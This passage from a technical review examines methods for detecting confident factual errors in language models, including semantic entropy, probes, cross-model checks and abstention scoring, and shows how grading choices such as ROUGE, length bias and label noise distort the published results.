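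The same reasoning applies to whether a model should answer at all. Kalai and colleagues propose tests that give one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of $L$ points for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above

$$t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would score 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 on average, so the model should abstain. Ordinary accuracy tests have no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

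Four leading models from 2025 were tested on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with the penalty for a wrong answer stated in each question. The models abstained more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have scored higher by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple detector in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether its answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. The table shows the results for questions that did not mention penalties. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

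| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with consistency check | Wrong, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check prevented about two thirds of the wrong answers and lost about one seventh of the right ones. It still looks worse on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, but it raised every model's score when there was a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

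These results also show that disagreement between answers is still a useful signal in models much larger than the open ones used in most detection studies. But the model gave a wrong answer that passed the check on 9–20% of the questions.

### When errors are rare

A threshold that works well on one model's output may work poorly on another's. Suppose a biography contains 120 entities, and a detector has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, close to what Obeso and colleagues' best probe achieved on long answers. The table shows the results if 15% of the entities are wrong, as in HalluEntity, and if only 2% are.

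| | 15% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entities | 18 | 2.4 |
| Errors flagged | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| Correct entities flagged | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| Share of flags that are errors | 55% | 12.5% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but a reader of the second biography has to check about eight names to find one error. For a share of wrong entities $\pi$, a recall $r$ and a false positive rate $f$, precision is

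$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

If only 2% of the entities are wrong, the detector would have to reduce its false positive rate from 10% to 1.4%, while keeping its recall at 70%, for half of its flags to be correct.

A change in the error rate also spoils calibration. Suppose someone calibrates a detector on text with 15% wrong entities, then uses it on text with 2%. If the scores of wrong entities and those of correct ones are each distributed as before, an entity with a reported 50% chance of being wrong actually has about a 10% chance. Multiplying the reported odds by the ratio of the new odds of error to the old corrects this, but it requires an estimate of the new error rate. At a rate of 2%, someone has to check about 1,000 entities to find 20 errors.

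## Why do confident errors escape detection?

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to "Leeds" as the birthplace of two people. One was born there, but the other was born in York, and a popular website lists Leeds by mistake and many other pages have copied the error. If the model spreads the remaining 0.03 in the same way for both people, every score based on these probabilities, including likelihood and entropy, will be identical for the right and wrong answers. Sampling ten answers doesn't help, because nearly all of them will be "Leeds" for both people.

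This limits how well such scores can work. Call an answer stable if the model repeats it in every sample. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers that are stable, and $b$ the share of right answers that are. Stable answers all have the lowest possible uncertainty. Even if a score ranked every other wrong answer above every right one, its AUROC would be only

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}=1-a+\frac{ab}{2}$$

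In the tests by Li, Dai and Li described earlier, about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on one question set were stable, meaning identical in all ten samples. If 60% of its right answers were also stable, the maximum AUROC would be 0.92. Even with this high AUROC, a detector would miss every stable error unless it also flagged every stable right answer.

The argument applies only to scores computed from the model's distribution over answers to one question. The model's activations or another model's answers might still differ between the two people.

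### The clustering critique

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering, which sorts items into groups without examples of the correct grouping. Semantic entropy explicitly groups answers by meaning, while graph-based scores do so indirectly by estimating how many distinct meanings the answers contain. Clustering can show whether a model's answers agree with each other, but not whether they are correct.

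P(True) has also been described as clustering, because activations linked to high and low values of P(True) formed separate groups in Qwen2.5 32B. This is a stretch, since many other judgements by a model would probably show a similar pattern. But P(True) does share clustering's weakness, because a model that has learned a false birthplace will probably also judge it to be true.

Chen and colleagues then compared the lists of answers that each score ranked as most uncertain, using Qwen2.5 32B on a set of science questions. They report the number of answers on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The table instead shows the share of one list that also appears on the other, along with the overlap expected by chance.

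| Scores compared | Most uncertain 10% | Most uncertain 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and graph-based score | 24% | 42% |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 15% | 37% |
| Graph-based score and P(True) | 37% | 58% |
| Two unrelated scores | 10% | 30% |

Someone who checks only the most doubtful tenth of the answers would therefore check very different answers depending on which score they used. This result counts against Chen and colleagues' claim that the scores are all essentially the same, because scores that measured the same internal consistency should agree more often.

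One reply is that semantic entropy was only meant to detect confabulations, which Farquhar and colleagues define as wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. A model that repeats a misconception isn't uncertain, so a low score is correct. Chen and colleagues consider a similar objection, that these scores should measure belief rather than truth, and answer that researchers grade them by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy this way, counting all wrong answers. But the mismatch is in how people use and test the score. A low semantic entropy is good evidence against a confabulation but weak evidence that the answer is true.

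### Errors on questions the model can answer

In the birthplace example, the model had learned the wrong answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for a stranger case, in which a model can answer correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask each question several times and keep those the model always answers correctly.
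2. Ask again after an introduction that should not change the answer. In one version, the user wants help with a big school project. In another, a student called Bob is taking a hard test and only needs half marks to pass.
3. Measure the model's certainty in its answers by the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, or semantic entropy.
4. Count a wrong answer as a confident error if its certainty is above the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

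When open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters answered trivia questions and real Google queries, 10–40% of their wrong answers were above the threshold. The largest model did no better than a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. Post-training made the problem worse. About 20% of the pretrained Mistral 7B's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while after post-training about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

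Any threshold will miss some errors, so these percentages alone don't show that confident errors are a distinct type. Better evidence is that the same questions often produced confident errors after both introductions. For Llama on trivia, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Still, the introductions were designed to cause mistakes, so the study doesn't show how common confident errors are in ordinary use.

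### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that people often answer with a misconception. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each question and computed their semantic entropy, which averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, out of a possible 1.61. The samples nearly always agreed, whether right or wrong, so semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77–0.92 for linear probes trained on the models' activations.

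The gap seems specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93–0.95 with Qwen2 7B, about as good as a simple classifier based on activations. On TruthfulQA, P(True)'s AUROC dropped to 0.48, while the classifier's stayed at 0.93.

This appears to contradict the argument by Cheang and colleagues that activations show whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is true. But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labelled pairs of right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions and tested on other pairs from the same set. Semantic entropy used no labels. The answers were also supplied with the questions, so the probes were not tested on text the model had written.

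Probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.39–0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. Training on several question sets raised the average to 0.73–0.91 for the five post-trained models tested.

There is some evidence that the same information affects what a model writes. Cho and colleagues changed Qwen2 7B's activations while it was answering. Pushing them towards the "correct" direction lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%, and pushing them away from it raised the rate to 61%.

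### Does post-training make errors more confident?

The largest study of this question is *The Alignment Paradox* by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026). They gave 22,267 trivia and general-knowledge questions to five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and a post-trained version. They counted an answer as confident if its length-normalised likelihood was at least 0.95. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

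| Model | Confident errors before post-training | Confident errors after | Share of confident answers that were wrong, before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, partly because the post-trained models gave two to four times as many confident answers. Most of the additional answers were right, so the last two columns are more useful. If the scores were calibrated, no more than 5% of the confident answers should be wrong. All five pretrained models met this standard, and none of the post-trained models did.

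Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed that 493 were real. One model named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a confidence of 0.992, and another gave the capital of Saskatchewan as Saskatoon (it is Regina) with a confidence of 0.987.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B at four stages of Tülu 3, a training process whose intermediate versions are public, to see which part of post-training increased confident errors. The number of these errors rose from 63 (4% of confident answers) before post-training to 258 (8%) after the model learned to imitate example answers, 621 (12%) after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and 852 (13%) after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so a change in length doesn't explain the increase.

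They blame the increase largely on the formula used in preference training. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer and minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that linear probes use to turn a total into a number between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ is how much further the model now favours the preferred answer than it did before this training, measured in log-probability, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is 0.13 when $\beta\Delta$ is 2, 0.02 when it is 4 and 0.002 when it is 6. It never reaches zero, so training always rewards a wider gap, even if the model has no information about which answer is true.

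Their remedy is to cap the gap, with a lower cap where the original model was less certain. They tested it on an already post-trained Mistral 7B that made 1,615 confident errors. After eight passes through 3,000 pairs of answers, ordinary preference training raised the count to 2,409, and the capped version lowered it to 1,559. After one pass, the counts were 1,630 and 1,591. Because one pass of ordinary training added only 15 confident errors, this experiment does not show that the formula caused the tenfold increases in the main results.

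### How much of the increase comes from the prompt?

The pretrained and post-trained models also received different prompts. Both prompts included an instruction to answer with only a name, but the pretrained models also received two worked examples, while the post-trained models received the instruction in their usual chat format without examples. To separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training, Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models a bare question with no chat format.

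| Model | Before post-training | After, chat format | After, bare question | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

For Llama and Qwen, most of the increase in overconfidence disappeared with the chat format. These counts therefore don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence.

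The comparison is also uneven because the bare prompt lacks the instruction and worked examples in the pretrained models' prompt, although Huang and colleagues describe the two prompts as identical. Without them, a post-trained model may answer in a full sentence, and the less predictable words would lower its average confidence. The bare prompt could therefore make some confident errors look less confident. A fairer test would give both versions of each model the same instruction and examples.

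Some of the results are also inconsistent. Qwen3 8B makes 1,768 confident errors in the main results, a 35-fold increase, but 924 in this comparison, a tenfold increase. Mistral's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after post-training in the main results, but rises on both question sets in a more detailed breakdown. The exact multiples are therefore not very reliable. The direction is more believable, because confident errors increased in every version of the counts and Simhi and colleagues saw the same change in Mistral.

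### Does semantic entropy stop working after post-training?

Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 after. This seems to conflict with earlier results. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across the six chat models tested by Farquhar and colleagues, and it scored 0.81 on trivia with the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B.

The likely explanation is that the 0.51 covers only confident answers. Huang and colleagues don't specify which answers they used for it, but they do for a similar score, the agreement among ten samples. They tested that score on 500 right and 500 wrong answers, all with a confidence of at least 0.95, and its AUROC was 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for Qwen3 8B. A model usually repeats such answers whether they are right or wrong. If it repeated all of them, $a$ and $b$ in the earlier formula would both be 1 and the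 AUROC could not exceed 0.5.

Chen and colleagues recommend testing scores separately on the most confident answers, which is a sensible way to study confident errors. But the result can't be compared with an AUROC for all answers. A score can do well overall and still perform close to chance on the most confident ones.

The models repeated their confident errors less often at a higher sampling temperature. Mistral repeated 68% of them at a temperature of 0.7 and 44% at 1.0, the temperature Farquhar and colleagues used. Qwen repeated 72% at 0.7 and 50% at 1.0. However, the AUROC of agreement between samples rose only to 0.55 for Mistral and 0.53 for Qwen, presumably because right answers also varied more.

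Other scores did somewhat better on the confident answers. The entropy of the final token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen, so these probabilities still reflected a little uncertainty. Linear probes trained to separate right and wrong confident answers scored 0.73–0.82, depending on the Mistral version and layer.

Entropy-based detection is not enough to make the answers safe. To catch 95% of the confident errors, a detector would also have to flag 85% of Mistral's right answers and 76% of Qwen's. Discarding the most doubtful fifth of the confident answers raised accuracy from 75% to 78% for Mistral and from 74% to 79% for Qwen.

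### How one error hides the next

An error can also look certain because of an earlier one. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a woman was born in Leeds. It gives a 95% chance that she went to school there if it has already written that she was born there, and a 5% chance if it has written that she was born elsewhere. Before it writes anything, the probability that she went to school in Leeds is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41. After it writes that she was born there, the probability is 0.95. The model has no new information about her, but if both statements are false, the one about her school now looks much more certain than the one about her birthplace did.

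*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this effect in long answers by open Qwen3 models. It used a web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. When a model began an unsupported claim, its entropy rose sharply but fell by half within one token. The model's disagreement with a larger model took three to five tokens to fall by half.

Semantic entropy was also lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim:

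| Model | First unsupported claim | Following unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

This matters because there were 10,900 following errors and only 2,858 first errors. But the table includes only unsupported claims. If semantic entropy also falls for true claims later in an answer, it might still separate true claims from false ones just as well.

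Chakrabarti also found that errors cluster, especially in larger models. With Qwen3 0.6B, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported. With Qwen3 8B, which made fewer errors overall, it was 1.71 times as likely. Some of this clustering may happen because obscure details tend to appear next to each other, which would produce clusters even if one error did not cause the next.

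A detector can avoid part of the problem by prompting the model about each fact in a new session, without the earlier text. In the example, the prompt about the woman's school would not include the model's earlier output that she was born in Leeds.

### Asking a different model

Even when a model's own answers always agree, another model might disagree with them. At ICLR 2026, Hamidieh and colleagues proposed using this disagreement between models. The argument at the start of this section doesn't apply to their approach, because the second model has its own distribution over answers.

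Chakrabarti's experiments give some idea of how useful this is. For each possible next token $x$, they compare the log-probability from the model that is writing, $p_M$, with that from a stronger model, $p_O$:

$$\delta(x)=\log p_M(x)-\log p_O(x)$$

The important quantity is the variance of $\delta$ across the possible tokens. A high variance means the writing model greatly overrates some tokens compared with others. The variance can be high even when that model is confident, and no score based on that model alone can measure it.

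Chakrabarti then adjusted the probabilities during generation to reduce this variance while keeping the average disagreement the same. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% in six models from three families. The adjustment uses the stronger model at every step, so some of the benefit may come from facts that only the stronger model has learned. The pattern of disagreement was less useful for detecting unsupported tokens, with an AUROC of 0.68–0.71.

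Checking answers against a second model also raises false alarms when the second model is wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 confident answers, 20 of them wrong. A weaker model repeats 12 of the errors and disagrees with the other eight, but it also disagrees with 16 of the right answers. The check flags 24 answers, and only a third of them are errors.

The 12 repeated errors are a bigger problem, because more samples from either model won't reveal them. Models are most likely to share an error when they learned from similar text in which the error is common, as with the copied birthplace. They may also share an error that no text states, if the wrong answer is closely associated with the question.

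Huang and colleagues' sample of 500 confident errors suggests that such associations are common. In 44% of cases, the model gave an answer closely related to the correct one, such as naming Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. In 32% it chose a better-known or more typical answer, as with Saskatoon, and in 15% it chose a prominent figure of the same period. Other models trained on similar text could easily make the same mistakes.

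The remaining 9% were plausible guesses where the model had apparently learned nothing useful, such as a made-up founding year for a university. Two models are less likely to invent the same year, so a second model should help most with arbitrary details and least with popular misconceptions. However, these percentages come from single models and don't measure how often two models agree on an error.

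### Rewording the question

Simhi and colleagues showed that a change of wording can turn a right answer into a confident error, so another change might reverse it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked trivia and other factual questions in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings, and divided the wrong answers into three types:

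- The error is recoverable if the model answers correctly in at least one version. They call this a semantic illusion.
- The error is persistent if the model is wrong in every version and never expresses doubt. They call this a confabulation.
- The model expresses uncertainty if it is never right but admits doubt in at least one version.

They use "confabulation" to mean almost the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean, which is answers that change arbitrarily. A persistent error is also not always a confident error in the sense used here, because the model may give a different wrong answer each time.

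With ten wordings per question, 62% of the errors were recoverable, 36% were persistent and 2% came with an expression of uncertainty. An error counted as recoverable if even one wording produced the right answer. In the median case, Gemma answered correctly in 17% of the 30 wordings and Llama in 13%, so taking the most common answer would rarely fix the error. Some recoveries may also be luck, since a guess with a 3% chance of being right has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts.

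Allowing the model to express uncertainty had a larger effect. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with an expression of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. However, an expression of uncertainty in just one of the many versions was enough to count. Huang and colleagues used a single prompt of this kind, and its effect varied widely by model. The prompt removed 75% of Qwen3 8B's confident errors but also 35% of its right answers. It removed only 8% of the confident errors for Mistral 7B and 5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

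The few persistent errors that remain under this instruction are hard to detect. Seven methods based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of them, compared with 36% of the recoverable errors. Without the instruction, the averages were almost equal, at 34% and 36%. The methods varied widely, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular one. Methods that use internal activations found persistent errors better than methods that look for expressions of doubt in the text, which is consistent with the TruthfulQA results.

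### Checking against outside evidence

An outside source doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it can expose an error that the model repeats every time. This is why, in the experiment by Varshney and colleagues, GPT-3.5 caught far more of its wrong phrases with a web search than from memory.

A model can repeat an error even when given evidence against it. Huang and colleagues took questions that Mistral 7B had confidently answered wrong and asked them again with a passage or database record that contained the right answer. The model still got 32% wrong, and about 11 percentage points of the 68% it corrected came from the change in the prompt's format rather than from the evidence. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that add outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of persistent errors, perhaps because the added information often did not include the missing fact.

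A detector has an easier task, because it only has to check whether the answer disagrees with the evidence. A separate program or model can make this comparison, so the model that made the error does not have to check its own answer. The method still needs a reliable source. In the example of the person born in York, a web search might return the same pages that copied the wrong birthplace.

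## How far can the published results be trusted?

An AUROC depends on both the detector's scores and the labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. Experiments often involve thousands of answers, so people rarely label them all. Instead, a program labels each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and labeling mistakes affect the detector's AUROC.

### Grading by word overlap

For years, many researchers graded answers with ROUGE, a family of measures designed for summaries that count the words an answer shares with a reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Dividing its length by the number of words in the answer gives the precision $P$, and dividing by the number of words in the reference gives the recall $R$. The usual score combines the two:

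$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer counts as right if its score is above a threshold, such as 0.3 or 0.5.

Suppose a question asks where a woman was born, and the reference answer is "Leeds". A model replies "She was born in Leeds, a city in the north of England". The two texts share one word, so recall is 1 but precision is only 1/12. This gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.15, so the correct answer counts as wrong under a threshold of 0.3. With a one-word reference, an answer of $n$ words that contains it scores $2/(n+1)$, so that threshold rejects every answer of six words or more.

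ROUGE-L also accepts some wrong answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many episodes a television season had. The answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", because half the words match.

Some of the results described earlier relied on this kind of grading. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists *Semantic Uncertainty* and Duan and colleagues' tests of SAR among the studies that used ROUGE-L. The later *Nature* study of semantic entropy is more reliable in this respect because GPT-4 graded the answers.

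### What changed when a model did the grading

Janiak and colleagues measured how much the choice of grader matters. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from three sets: real Google queries, trivia, and questions about Wikipedia passages, asked without the passages. The researchers graded every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once by asking GPT-4o-mini whether the answer agreed with the reference. The table gives the AUROCs on the Google queries.

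| Score | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, model judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

For Mistral, perplexity lost most of its advantage over guessing with the model judge, while semantic entropy lost less. Janiak and colleagues report perplexity's fall as 45.9% because they divide the difference by the lower score. Divided by the original score of 0.852, the fall is 31%.

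Mistral's results changed more than Llama's, probably because Mistral more often gave long answers despite the instruction to be brief. ROUGE marked only 7.8% of its answers to the Google queries correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct. When the prompt included five short worked examples, the ROUGE figure rose to 20.9%, and semantic entropy's AUROC differed by only 0.04 between the two graders. ROUGE did not inflate every result, since semantic entropy scored higher with the judge (0.832) than with ROUGE (0.769) on trivia with Llama.

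To find out which grader was closer to the truth, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers. ROUGE and the judge each caught 95.7% of the wrong answers. But only 40.1% of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong really were wrong, compared with 73.6% for the judge. (One passage in the paper calls ROUGE's precision high, which its own table contradicts.)

The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both graders probably look worse in these figures than they would on a random sample. If the judge was right about all of Mistral's answers to the Google queries, at most 66% of those that ROUGE marked wrong were actually wrong, which still makes ROUGE's labels a poor basis for testing a detector.

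### Length bias

With ROUGE as the grader, answer length is the best detector in the table. This happens when the grade and the detector's score both depend on length.

Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each group are right. Length is then useless for finding errors, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader labels the short answers correctly but marks every long answer wrong. It labels 75 answers as wrong, 50 of them long, and 25 as right, all of them short. The measured AUROC of length rises to 0.83.

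A more complicated score can benefit in the same way if it tends to rise with length, as the uncertainty score based on sequence probability does. In the tests by Janiak and colleagues, semantic entropy also correlated with answer length, at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.89 for EigenScore, which measures how much a model's activations vary between samples. They also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. Four repetitions raised the AUROC on the Google queries from 0.852 to 0.964.

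Santilli and colleagues found the same bias in a broader comparison of eight uncertainty scores and seven ways of grading answers, using four models with about 7 billion parameters. Changing only the grader changed which scores came out best. Answer length was competitive with the real uncertainty methods when the grader measured word overlap or general similarity, but ranked last when the grader was a model trained or prompted to judge correctness. These model judges also agreed most closely with human grades of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B.

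Using only the recall from ROUGE-L would remove its dependence on length, and the long answer about Leeds would score 1. But "Leeds, York or Hull" would also score 1, so a model could pass by listing several guesses.

Answer length is sometimes a real sign of error. In the tests by Janiak and colleagues, length still had an AUROC of 0.62–0.69 with the model judge, because wrong answers were longer on average. When the prompt included worked examples, length did better than perplexity for Mistral, averaging 0.693 against 0.635. Length may have ranked lower in the study by Santilli and colleagues because their prompt asked for one brief sentence, which left less variation in length.

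Refusals may explain part of the effect. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a name. When given worked examples, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 Google queries. A detector that flags these refusals gets credit for finding errors, although the refusals contain no false statements.

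### Errors in the labels

Not all grading mistakes favour one detector over another. Santilli and colleagues worked out what happens when the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}-\tfrac12=(a+b-1)\big(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\big)$$

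If $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.90, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.755 and a true AUROC of 0.70 is measured as 0.67. Both detectors look worse than they are, but the better one still ranks first. When the mistakes are related to the score, as with length bias, the formula no longer applies and the ranking can change.

Length is the easiest such link to measure, but Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words might both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. Using a model as the judge removes the overlap problem but can introduce others. If the same model grades the answers and supplies the uncertainty score, it may make the same mistake twice, for example by marking a false birthplace as correct and also giving it a high P(True). Giving the judge a reference answer makes this less likely, since it can compare the two texts without having learned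 the fact.

A judge's decision can also change with the prompt, the choice of model or a random draw. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC could reach 0.04 with a single judge. That is a 95% range of about ±0.08, which is larger than many published differences between methods. Averaging four judges roughly halved the variation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit.

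### Test sets with ready-made answers

Even perfectly labelled answers can be a poor test if the wrong ones have a recognisable style. For example, the classifiers by Quevedo and colleagues did well on HaluEval without seeing the questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for this problem in six test sets, four of which supply ready-made right and wrong answers. On HaluEval, a baseline that compared only the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. Their own probe scored 0.96 on the supplied answers but only 0.62 on answers that the model wrote itself.

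In a comparison of 22 methods on Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of about 0.91 on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions without the answers in the prompt. SelfCheckGPT's NLI version scored 0.54 and mean token probability 0.56. A baseline based on wording reached 0.77 on the same set, so the probes may have owed some of their success to style.

Nearly all the methods scored between 0.39 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which tests whether an answer departs from a supplied document. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that none was reliably better than chance, but their table shows 0.78 for a probe that measures how activations vary across ten samples. They do not explain this exception.

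Other researchers have reported better results on RAGTruth, but those results may not be reliable. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), a leading method's performance on this dataset came largely from an accidental pattern in the data. All the detectors in that study performed close to chance on data unlike their training examples.

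### Choices made on the test data

Researchers often choose a threshold, a layer of the network or a sampling temperature after seeing which works best. If they use the test answers to choose, some of the apparent improvement is luck. For example, if someone tries ten unrelated, useless scores on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.56 on average.

Choosing a threshold on the same data used for evaluation is a common problem. Yeh and colleagues, for instance, chose the thresholds for HalluEntity on the same biographies they tested. Santilli and colleagues set the threshold for BERTScore, one of their graders, to 0.8 because this gave the best agreement with the human labels, then used those labels to compare it with other graders.

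Researchers also choose the grader, and could make a mediocre method look good by choosing a favourable one. Ielanskyi and colleagues checked how often each method ranked among the top three on their question sets. When they averaged several graders, perplexity, semantic entropy and the lowest token probability each did so 12.5% of the time. With the most favourable grader for each method, this rose to 44% for perplexity, 33% for semantic entropy and 50% for the lowest token probability.

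Researchers can even choose whether a high score counts as a sign of a wrong answer or a right one. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that three of six methods, including semantic entropy, gave higher uncertainty scores to right answers than to wrong ones. The tests used 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. A researcher could reverse these scores and report an AUROC above 0.5, but a user would need labelled answers to know that the scores had to be reversed.

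Janiak and colleagues may have reversed some scores in this way, since none of their AUROCs is below 0.5, even for methods that barely worked. If so, perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral might come from treating low rather than high perplexity as the sign of error. This would fit with Mistral's longer answers, which tend to score poorly on ROUGE, having lower perplexity.

### Short and long answers

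These grading studies all used short questions, most with a single reference answer. A biography has no reference answer, so the grader has to find evidence for each claim. Agreement between model judges and people on trivia is therefore weak evidence that the same judges can label long texts accurately.

Results for the detectors themselves don't carry over well either, as Obeso and colleagues found with semantic entropy. Mixing short and long answers in one test can also bring back length bias, particularly for methods that use the highest token score.

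### Results on current models

Most tests of these methods use open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, none of them commercial. But Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4, Villani and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Kalai and colleagues applied their consistency check to four leading models from 2025. None of the tests described here includes a leading model released in 2026.

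The trend with model size is too inconsistent to fill this gap. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe was 0.59 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.81 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On HaluBench, it was about 0.90 for both.

More information is available on how often recent models make factual errors, but the rates depend heavily on the questions. Aigazine's article on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reports results from a test that used prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations and had a model with web access check the answers.

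| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

By contrast, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions in SimpleQA, which are much harder. According to an OpenAI figure cited in Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. Without GPT-5.3 Instant's error rate, we can't tell how many errors remain.

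Newer models do not always make fewer errors, partly because models differ in how often they decline to answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither had access to sources, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best factual recall of any model on the AA-Omniscience benchmark but ranked only 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

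Low error rates make detectors harder to test. If 0.8% of claims are wrong, 1,000 claims contain eight errors. A grader that mislabels just 1% of claims at random will mark about ten true claims as false, so more than half of the labelled errors will be the grader's mistakes. By the formula above, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.68.

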